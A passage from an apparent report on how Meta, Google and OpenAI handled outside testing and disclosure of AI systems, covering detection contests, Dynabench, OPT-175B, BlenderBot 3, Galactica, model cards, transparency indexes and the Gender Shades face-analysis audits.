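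Most of the money went into data. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors in everyday settings without professional lighting. All of them agreed to let software alter their faces, unlike people in many earlier datasets.

Facebook used several face-swapping methods, but made most of the fakes with a type of network called an autoencoder. Its encoder learns to compress pictures of two people into a short description of features they share, such as pose and lighting. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from the description. To make a fake, the software compresses a picture of the first person and rebuilds it with the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face in the first person's pose.

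The contest used three sets of ten-second clips:

| Set | Clips | Share that were fake | How it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | 486 people, no added distortions |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 new people, one new face-swapping method, and distortions such as blur or moving text |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | Half the clips came from the internet; the rest showed 260 new people, some behind new overlays such as a dog mask |

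Entrants could see how their models scored on the public test during the contest. They never saw the hidden videos and had to submit their code for Facebook to run.

The contest drew 2,114 participants, who submitted more than 35,000 models. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best accuracy was 82.56 per cent on the public test and 65.18 per cent on the hidden one, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test, so none of its top three models won a prize. Facebook's researchers also entered, though they were not eligible for a prize. Their final model had run-time problems and did not appear in the ranking.

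The company's written announcement disclosed this drop and called deepfake detection "very much an unsolved problem". Schroepfer was more upbeat with reporters. According to VentureBeat, he told them that the winning models were 82 per cent accurate, but that was their accuracy on the public data.

The organisers ranked the entrants by log loss, a measure that takes a model's confidence into account. Each model estimated the probability that a video was fake. Its score for the video was then

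log loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the right answer)

A model that is certain and correct scores 0, and one that answers "50 per cent" every time scores 0.69. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, averaged 0.20 on Facebook's videos of actors. On the videos from the internet it averaged 0.66, only slightly better than answering "50 per cent" every time.

However, log loss rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong, and the models were better at ranking videos by how suspicious they looked. Dolhansky and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. The best models reached 0.734 on the internet videos, where guessing would give 0.5.

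As with the detector for GPT-2's text, false alarms would be a serious problem in real use, because nearly every video on Facebook is genuine. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fewer than one in a million might be deepfakes, and they proposed a measure to take account of this:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector catches, FP is the number of genuine videos it flags by mistake, and α is how many times rarer fakes are in real traffic than in the test. If Facebook had set the winning model to catch 90 per cent of the fakes from the internet, it would have flagged roughly 770 genuine videos for every 900 fakes it caught, so about 54 per cent of its flags would have been correct. If fakes are 100 times rarer in real traffic, the weighted precision is 900 / (900 + 77,000), or about 1 per cent. If the same model were set to catch only 10 per cent of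 the fakes, its weighted precision would be about 33 per cent. A detector this weak could perhaps help a person choose which videos to examine, but Facebook could hardly have let it delete videos on its own.

After the contest, researchers at the University of Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich tried to trick the winning models before Facebook published the code. This was closer to red teaming than the contest was, because the researchers were looking for faults in finished systems.

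In June 2020 Schroepfer said that Facebook intended to use the challenge's findings to improve its existing detector, though Engadget told readers not to expect the winning models on the site soon. That November, Meta AI's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) reported that a new detector, trained on the challenge's videos, was in production. It combined eight networks of a design called EfficientNet, which the winners had also favoured.

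Facebook therefore appears to have modified a product within six months, though it is the only source for this and did not report how much better the new detector was. It is also hard to tell how much outsiders contributed and how much came from the dataset, which Facebook had paid for and could have used without holding a contest. The choice of EfficientNet suggests that Facebook's engineers learned something from the winners, but they might have chosen the same design anyway.

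The contest's ranking also drew criticism. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) points out that the top five scores were so close that removing a few fake videos, or adding slightly more blur, could have changed the order. Hidden tests are still used, however. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a later contest in which the best entries were also run on private data, with no major changes in the ranking.

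### The Hateful Memes Challenge

In May 2020 Facebook opened a second contest, with $100,000 in prizes and a dataset of more than 10,000 memes (Meta AI, 2020). Entrants had to build a system that could tell whether a meme, a picture with a caption, was hate speech. A caption about how nice somebody smells is harmless with a picture of roses but insulting with a picture of a skunk, so a system that analyzes only the words cannot tell the two memes apart.

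In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built this difficulty into the data. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, and trained annotators rebuilt suitable memes with licensed stock photographs. For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for a different picture or caption that would make it harmless. These near-copies stopped a model from scoring well just by learning which words or pictures usually go with hate.

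The annotators used a definition of hate speech that resembled Facebook's own rules. It covered attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. It allowed attacks on famous people that were not based on such characteristics, and any attack on terrorist groups. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, and experts settled the disputed cases. Entrants competed to apply the definition and had no way to question it through the contest.

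People who labelled the test set were right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the best model that Kiela and colleagues tried. More than 3,300 participants entered the challenge, and the winner scored an AUC of 0.845 on unseen memes, according to Meta AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020).

That figure and the human one measure different things, although they are almost identical. An AUC of 0.845 means that the model rated a hateful meme above a harmless one in 84.5 per cent of random pairs. DrivenData, the company that hosted the contest, reports on its page *Hateful Memes* that the top five models had an accuracy of between 70 and 75 per cent. That was about ten points below the human result, although the human result came from a different set of memes.

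Facebook did not name any product that would change as a result of the contest. The official competition report, *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2021), gives the aim as further research on systems that combine text and images, and by that standard the contest succeeded. The winners published their code, so Facebook's moderation engineers could have used it, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

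### Dynabench

A test set that never changes becomes less useful as developers build models to do well on it. *Dynabench* (2021) describes models that quickly reached outstanding scores on standard tests but still failed on simple examples. In September 2020 Facebook opened Dynabench, a website where people tried to fool a model while it was running.

Suppose the model judges whether a restaurant review is positive. A visitor might write, "I would happily pay double never to eat here again." If the model calls this positive, perhaps because of the word "happily", the visitor has found a mistake that no person would make. Researchers can collect many such examples, train a better model on them and invite people to fool that one too. A model's score is the share of attempts that fool it. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) presented this score as a better sign of a model's quality than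 results on a fixed test.

This comes closer to red teaming than the two contests do, because participants attack a model instead of building one. But the score depends on who takes part, so a model may look stronger in its second month only because the most inventive participants have lost interest.

Dynabench began with four language tasks. A year later, Facebook AI (2021) let outside researchers set up their own tasks for free. MLCommons, an industry association that runs performance tests for AI, later formed a working group to develop Dynabench. Facebook thus gave up some control over the tests, which it had not done in either contest. No Facebook product is known to have changed because of Dynabench.

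### OPT-175B: testing after release

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. Anyone could download the smaller versions.

OpenAI's customers could send GPT-3 a request and read its answer, while a researcher who had OPT-175B's weights could examine the model's internal workings, train it further and repeat an experiment exactly, knowing the company had not changed the model. Meta decided who got access, but it could not control what researchers tested once they had the weights.

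Meta also published the logbook its engineers had kept during training, which records crashes, failed machines and improvised repairs. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) counted at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in about two months. Few companies had disclosed such details, which other researchers could use to judge how difficult it would be to train a model of this size and how much computing power it would take.

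In the paper, Meta's researchers reported that OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic language and showed more stereotypes in most categories they tested. It could produce abusive language even after a fairly innocent prompt. They suspected this was partly because the training data included unmoderated discussions from Reddit. They concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment".

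Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed the year before, welcomed the release in an interview with MIT Technology Review. But she asked whether Meta had tested the model rigorously enough, and whether the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable harms.

Meta documented the toxicity and restricted access to the largest model. The restriction may have had several causes, since Meta had reason to keep such a costly model from competitors and OpenAI had set a precedent for releasing models cautiously.

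### BlenderBot 3

Three months later Meta released a chatbot built on OPT-175B to the public. BlenderBot 3 could search the internet and talk about almost any subject. Adults in the United States could use it after accepting that it might make false or offensive statements and promising not to provoke such statements. Meta called it a research demonstration, so the launch did not strictly contradict the warning about commercial use, even though it let ordinary people use the technology.

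Users could mark a reply as bad and give a reason. They could also let Meta use their conversations for research. Reporters soon found replies that repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories or claimed that Donald Trump was still president.

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, responded with the first results a few days after the launch. A quarter of participants had given feedback on a total of 260,000 of the chatbot's messages. They had flagged 0.11 per cent as inappropriate, 1.36 per cent as nonsensical and 1 per cent as off-topic. She said the offensive replies were painful to see, but public demonstrations were necessary for building better systems.

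The first figure comes to about 286 messages. That is low, and the press had naturally quoted the worst messages. But the figure includes only messages that users chose to flag, and someone who was trying to get an offensive reply might enjoy it instead of reporting it.

In June 2023 Xu and colleagues described BlenderBot 3x in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They trained it on the public's conversations and feedback, using methods to separate helpful users from those trying to teach the model bad habits. People preferred it to BlenderBot 3, and it gave safer replies in difficult conversations. This is probably the clearest case of outside testing changing one of Meta's language models, though Meta's own researchers evaluated it.

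### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and other reference material. Meta promoted it as a tool that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Anyone could try it online.

Scientists quickly found that Galactica invented facts and references, sometimes attributing imaginary papers to real researchers. It also wrote a fluent article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested it on subjects he knew and found its answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone. He called this dangerous because such text could slip into real scientific papers.

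Meta took the Galactica demonstration down after three days. The team thanked people for their feedback and said that it had paused the demonstration but that researchers could still get the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

LeCun had a point, since some users had deliberately asked for nonsense. But Black was asking about his own field, as Meta had suggested scientists do.

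Judging by the dates, public criticism very likely caused Meta to withdraw Galactica. The critics may not have told Meta anything new, since the website had warned from the start that language models can make things up. But they showed how convincing the errors looked and made the demonstration embarrassing to keep online. Less than two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts, and kept it online.

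Meta had opened the demonstration to everyone on the first day. If it had first let a few hundred scientists test it privately, as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2, the company would probably have heard the same complaints before the launch.

### The research that Facebook stopped

In 2020 researchers at New York University started the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it showed them. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who ran the project, used this data to check Facebook's public archive of political advertisements and found that it was incomplete.

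Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. They refused, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its data tools.

Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). He wrote that the extension collected information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. He also cited the privacy programme that Facebook ran under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He noted that Facebook had offered researchers another dataset on political advertisements.

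Privacy was a serious concern for Facebook, and it had good reason to be suspicious when people described data collection as research. An academic had used a quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million people and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over its privacy failings.

The argument was much weaker here. Earlier in 2021, Facebook had told the news site Protocol that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose names and advertisements were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine of the FTC wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public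 interest.

The data that Facebook offered was not a full substitute either, because it covered only about three months before the election and left out advertisements shown fewer than 100 times. Researchers could not use it to find out what was missing from Facebook's other records.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, had a similar dispute with Facebook over Instagram. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers used its browser add-on to record which posts appeared in their feeds. The results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook disputed the method, and the disagreement was hard to settle because outsiders could not see how the ranking system worked.

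At a meeting in May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms of use and possibly European privacy law, since feeds contain posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data as soon as it arrived, and that anyone could check this in the published code. It took Facebook's mention of a "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue, and ended the project in July because it could not afford to fight such a large company in court. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted to help the researchers comply with its terms.

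In both cases, outsiders lost access and no product is known to have changed. At the time, Facebook was still supporting Dynabench, where it welcomed outsiders who found faults in its models. Unlike Dynabench, the two projects studied live products and did not let Facebook choose the questions or the data.

### What became of the review teams

In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who examined the possible harms of new products before launch. Meta said the work would continue in other parts of the company.

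A separate Responsible AI team had worked on subjects such as fairness and robustness since 2019. Canton moved there from the AI Red Team and became its head of engineering. In November 2023 Meta split up the team, sending most of its members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, according to The Information. A spokesperson said that Meta would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. Working closer to the products may have made it harder for these specialists to oppose a launch, as it may have for similar staff whom Google moved to DeepMind in 2024.

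In May 2025 NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* described internal plans to automate up to 90 per cent of Meta's risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had considered whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content, and product teams needed their approval. Under the new process, a team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

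Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex issues. The documents NPR had seen showed it was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw some room for automation. But he warned that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts, and that similar self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

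Meta's agreements with the FTC required it to review products for privacy, so these reviews were never purely voluntary. The law also limited the scope of the new process. According to NPR, Meta announced internally that its office in Ireland would keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Business Insider reported that Meta had attributed the cuts, in an internal memo, to the move from manual to automated reviews.

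## What did the companies disclose about their models, and what did they withhold?

Google, OpenAI and Meta all published documents about their models before 2023, often in formats researchers had proposed in 2018. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI began publishing more about how its models could fail and much less about how it had built them. All three companies scored lower for openness in 2025 than in 2024, partly because the scoring had become stricter.

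### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. Most of the researchers, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, worked at Google. They had noticed that biases in commercial systems came to light only after the systems were in use and some people had suffered from their errors.

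A model card has nine sections. The group's own example was a program that detects smiles in photographs.

- Model details: who built the model, when, and what type it is. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the smile detector in 2018.
- Intended use: what the model is for, and what it is not for. The smile detector is for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and not for judging emotions.
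- Factors: what might affect performance, such as a person's age or skin type, the camera or the lighting.
- Metrics: how the developers measure errors, and why they chose those measures.
- Evaluation data: which examples they used for the tests. Here it was CelebA, a public collection of photographs of celebrities.
- Training data: ideally in as much detail as the evaluation data.
- Quantitative analyses: the test results, for each group of people and for combinations of groups.
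- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, likely harms and what the developers did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: what remains untested. CelebA has no labels for skin type, so the developers could not compare results by skin type.

The quantitative analyses take the most work, because an overall figure can hide a large error in a small group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector reports 500 smiles. Forty of them are on older men, and 12 of those are mistakes. The other 460 include 23 mistakes. One useful measure is

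false discovery rate = wrong reports of a smile / all reports of a smile

The overall rate is 35 / 500, or 7 per cent, but for older men it is 12 / 40, or 30 per cent. The real smile detector also had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combinations of groups because of cases like a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women, since it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

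The model card proposal let companies keep training data and techniques confidential and publish only basic facts about them. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writers, and they doubted that cards would soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says a card is expected to accompany a model "after careful review" has found that the benefits outweigh the risks. By then, the company has already decided to release the model.

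### Datasheets and system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for the data that developers use to train and test models. The name comes from the electronics industry, where even a simple capacitor has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results.

Their questions cover why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. The more pointed questions include whether the people in the data agreed to its use and how much the creators paid the workers who collected it.

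Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all of the datasheet's questions before collecting any data. They opposed automating the answers because they hoped answering would make people reconsider their plans. Somebody who must write down whether the people in a set of photographs gave consent may decide to ask for it. A datasheet could therefore improve a dataset even if no outsider read it.

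A model card describes a single model, but a product such as DALL·E 2 also has filters on users' requests, a monitoring system and rules about who may use it. Two products with the same model can carry very different risks. In 2022, OpenAI published a system card for DALL·E 2 that covered these safeguards as well as the model. It wrote in its later DALL·E 3 card that it had taken inspiration from both model cards and system cards.

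Model cards have no separate section for red teaming. System cards are longer and have room to describe it, but they have no agreed list of sections, so a company can omit a subject without leaving a section visibly empty.

### Four models compared

With GPT-3, OpenAI published a model card, statistics on the languages in the training data, unfiltered samples of the model's writing, and examples of overlap between the training data and the tests. Google described its chatbot model in *LaMDA* (2022). Zhang and colleagues at Meta included a model card and a datasheet in their paper on OPT-175B. The table compares what the companies disclosed about these three language models and DALL·E 2.

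| | GPT-3 (2020) | LaMDA (2022) | DALL·E 2 (2022) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages, Wikipedia and two book collections that OpenAI did not identify | 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text, by broad category | Captioned images from public and licensed sources, with no list of the sources | A list of existing collections, including Reddit discussions |
| Size | 175 billion parameters | 137 billion parameters | 3.5 billion parameters in the main image generator | 175 billion parameters |
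| Computing power | About 3 × 10²³ calculations | 1,024 specialised chips for about 58 days | No total | 992 graphics processors, plus a logbook of the training |
| Tests | Language tasks; bias by gender, race and religion | Ratings of quality, safety and factual support | Red teaming; probes for stereotypes | Language tasks; toxicity and stereotypes |
| Testers | OpenAI's researchers, named as authors | Google's researchers, named as authors, and unnamed paid raters | OpenAI's staff and 23 outside researchers | Meta's researchers, named as authors |
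| Failures found | Link between Muslims and violence | Some unsafe or false answers even after further training | Stereotypes; ways around the filter for sexual images | More toxic language than GPT-3 |
| Safeguards | Access for vetted customers | Training for safety; a tool for looking up facts | Filters, monitoring and a small first group of users | Access to the full model by application |

Each company disclosed some failures, but their tests varied in depth. In the *Dario Amodei Press Statement*, OpenAI called its study of GPT-3's biases "a first step". *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) explains that raters judged whether LaMDA's answers were sensible, specific and interesting, whether they broke a safety policy, and whether outside sources supported them.

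Meta published the most about how it had built its model. Zhang and colleagues even reported that developing OPT-175B had one seventh the carbon footprint of GPT-3. Meta probably had less to lose from openness than OpenAI did, because it wanted researchers to study the model and was not selling access to it.

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI gave no total for computing power and described the image sources only in general terms, but it explained its safeguards at length, including steps to prevent realistic pictures of real people's faces. *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (Bouchard, 2022) also describes how OpenAI removed near-identical training images to make the model less likely to memorise them.

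### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirmed that GPT-4, like GPT-3, was a Transformer, and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data and then adjusted it with human feedback. The report gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. OpenAI had published most of these details for GPT-3 less than three years earlier.

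One graph in the report shows how accurately OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The horizontal axis shows each model's computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can compare the models but can't tell how much computing power any of them used.

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for withholding details. It planned to share more details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. It did not name the third parties or say when it would share the details.

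Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding information at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI objected that people need to know what is in the training data to judge a model's biases and decide where not to use it.

OpenAI's two reasons, competition and safety, both partly justify withholding the training method, which could help a competitor or a group trying to build a dangerous model. Safety is a much weaker reason for withholding information about the data. A general list of sources would hardly help an attacker, although it might help a competitor or a publisher considering a copyright claim. OpenAI gave both reasons for everything it withheld, so readers cannot tell which one applied to which detail.

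OpenAI did disclose some problems with its tests. A minority of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It had also accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench, a well-known set of tests, into the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. Schmidt's objection still applies, because an outsider who reads about a bias in GPT-4's system card cannot trace that bias to the training data.

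### Did developers fill in their model cards?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the models shared on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only about 43 per cent (32,111 of 74,970) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Software then searched each card for keywords to determine which sections were filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
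|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model, but much less often how well it worked or where it failed. Only about 27 per cent of the model cards with an evaluation section, or roughly 4 per cent of all cards, contained performance results. Those results tended to be overall figures, so readers seldom got the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

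The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling. The share with an environmental section also rose, from a very low level, but software had written about 85 per cent of those sections. Developers seem to have been more willing to document something when it took no effort, although Gebru and colleagues had seen the effort as part of the benefit.

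The study covers more than 6,000 accounts, many of them far smaller than Google or Meta, so it shows how widely the format was adopted in general rather than how the three companies used it. A keyword search also cannot show whether a section is accurate.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group:

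effect = change with a new card − change without one

Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent in the control group, so the estimated effect was slightly negative. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 per cent, while downloads in the control group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, so the holiday doesn't explain the difference very well. Together, the two batches are weak evidence that a good card attracts users. If it does, developers have a commercial reason to write one, but perhaps also to make it flattering.

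### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored large AI companies on what they disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. For the first edition, the researchers scored ten companies using public information and let them dispute the results. The highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, which Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes as unimpressive.

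*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked 19 developers to submit reports about themselves, and 14 did. These companies could earn points by publishing information for the first time, and on average they disclosed something new on about 17 indicators. The paper concluded that the index, along with other pressure, was making companies more open.

The scores fell in 2025, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported.

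| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average score rose by 21 points in 2024, but Google's rose by 7, Meta's by 6 and OpenAI's by 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from other companies, including some that the researchers had not scored before.

The 2025 scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones because the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. Some of the fall was real, because some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. Only 30 per cent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

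Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in 2025, but Google and OpenAI scored zero in the category that covers a model's size and architecture. Companies often published test results, but usually not in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its tests overlapped with its training data, although OpenAI had been fairly open about this with GPT-4.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM scored 95, so companies could have disclosed far more. Stanford University (2025) attributed the differences mainly to how much each company chose to prioritise openness. The 2025 edition still appeared to be the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it.

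The index measures what a company discloses, but timing matters too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card, a format that Google researchers had helped to invent. The company told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. People who started using the model in March had no card to consult when deciding whether to use it.

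### Who could act on a disclosure?

Publishing a model's faults can change a company's behavior if someone reads the document and can penalize the company for them. Customers are the most obvious readers. A software developer who reads the smile detector's card can choose another model or avoid using the detector on older men. Customers of the largest models have fewer alternatives and less chance to check what they read. By 2025, companies offered many notable models only through online services and rarely shared the training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

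People affected by a model are often not its customers. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that these people could use a model card to seek redress. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. A rejected loan applicant may not know which model the bank used, and needs a legal right as well as a card to challenge the decision.

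Before 2023, regulators could not stop the release of a general-purpose model, even if its model card was alarming. Disclosure may have had more influence on lawmakers. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 index contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress.

Writing a document can also influence the people who write it, as Gebru and colleagues hoped. A team that has to report results by age and gender must first test for differences, and may fix the problems it finds. Mitchell and colleagues offered a partial example in their second card, for software that rates how toxic a comment is. The software's first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated such comments much more equally. But users had reported the problem before the card came out, and Mitchell and colleagues argued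 only that a card at launch might have helped the developers find it sooner.

It is hard to attribute any of the three companies' main release decisions before 2023 to a published document. OpenAI fixed a gap in DALL·E 2's filter because testers had reported it before the launch. Google's reviewers often recommended a model card or data card as a condition of release, so the card resulted from the release decision.

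OPT-175B is a better test because Meta published its paper before releasing BlenderBot 3. Meta released that chatbot to the public three months later, despite the paper's warning about commercial use. It also launched Galactica with a website warning that the model could invent facts.

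## Did audits that companies had not invited change them more?

In spring 2017 two researchers tested three companies' face analysis products without asking permission. The products got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in 21 to 35 per cent of cases. A re-test fifteen months later found that all three companies had cut that error rate by at least half. This is better evidence of change than most invited tests provide, because outsiders measured the products both before and after. Showing that the audit caused the change is harder.

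The three companies were IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. The researchers could not include Google because it offered no public gender classifier at the time. The case is still a useful comparison because IBM and Microsoft had no more legal obligation to test their products for bias than Google did.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became interested in the subject when face analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask, as she recounted in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). Her co-author, Timnit Gebru, then worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies they were auditing.

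*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two existing sets of faces that researchers used for testing. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of the first set and 86 per cent of the second. Only about 22 of the 500 people in the first set were darker-skinned women, so a product could misclassify all of them and still be right 95.6 per cent of the time.

They therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high proportion of women, and together their members had a wide range of skin colours.

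Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces by skin type rather than race, because people of the same race can have very different skin and racial categories vary between countries. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin cancer, and a dermatologist decided the final labels. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that a label one step too high or low would usually leave a person in the same group.

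They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017 with the same access any developer had, so they didn't need the companies' cooperation. A company can still object to such research, as Facebook did when outsiders studied its platforms. Each product labelled a face as male or female, and the error rate is the share of a group's faces it labelled wrongly.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
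|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the collection and about one of the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the faces but between 61 and 72 per cent of each product's errors.

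Differences between the countries' photographs cannot fully explain the gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the result using only the South African portraits, which were consistent and showed people of many skin types. In that group, Microsoft's product classified all the men and lighter-skinned women correctly but misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

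### Testing the same products again

In December 2017 the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published the results with the names included. Security researchers often do something similar with software flaws, so that the maker has time to fix a flaw but cannot keep it secret indefinitely.

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days. In August 2018, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same faces. It also tested Amazon and a small company called Kairos, neither of which the first audit had covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

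| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

The improvements are much too large to be due to chance. Microsoft's product misclassified about 56 darker-skinned women in 2017 and about four in 2018.

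To estimate how much of this was due to the audit, one would need to compare the two groups of companies:

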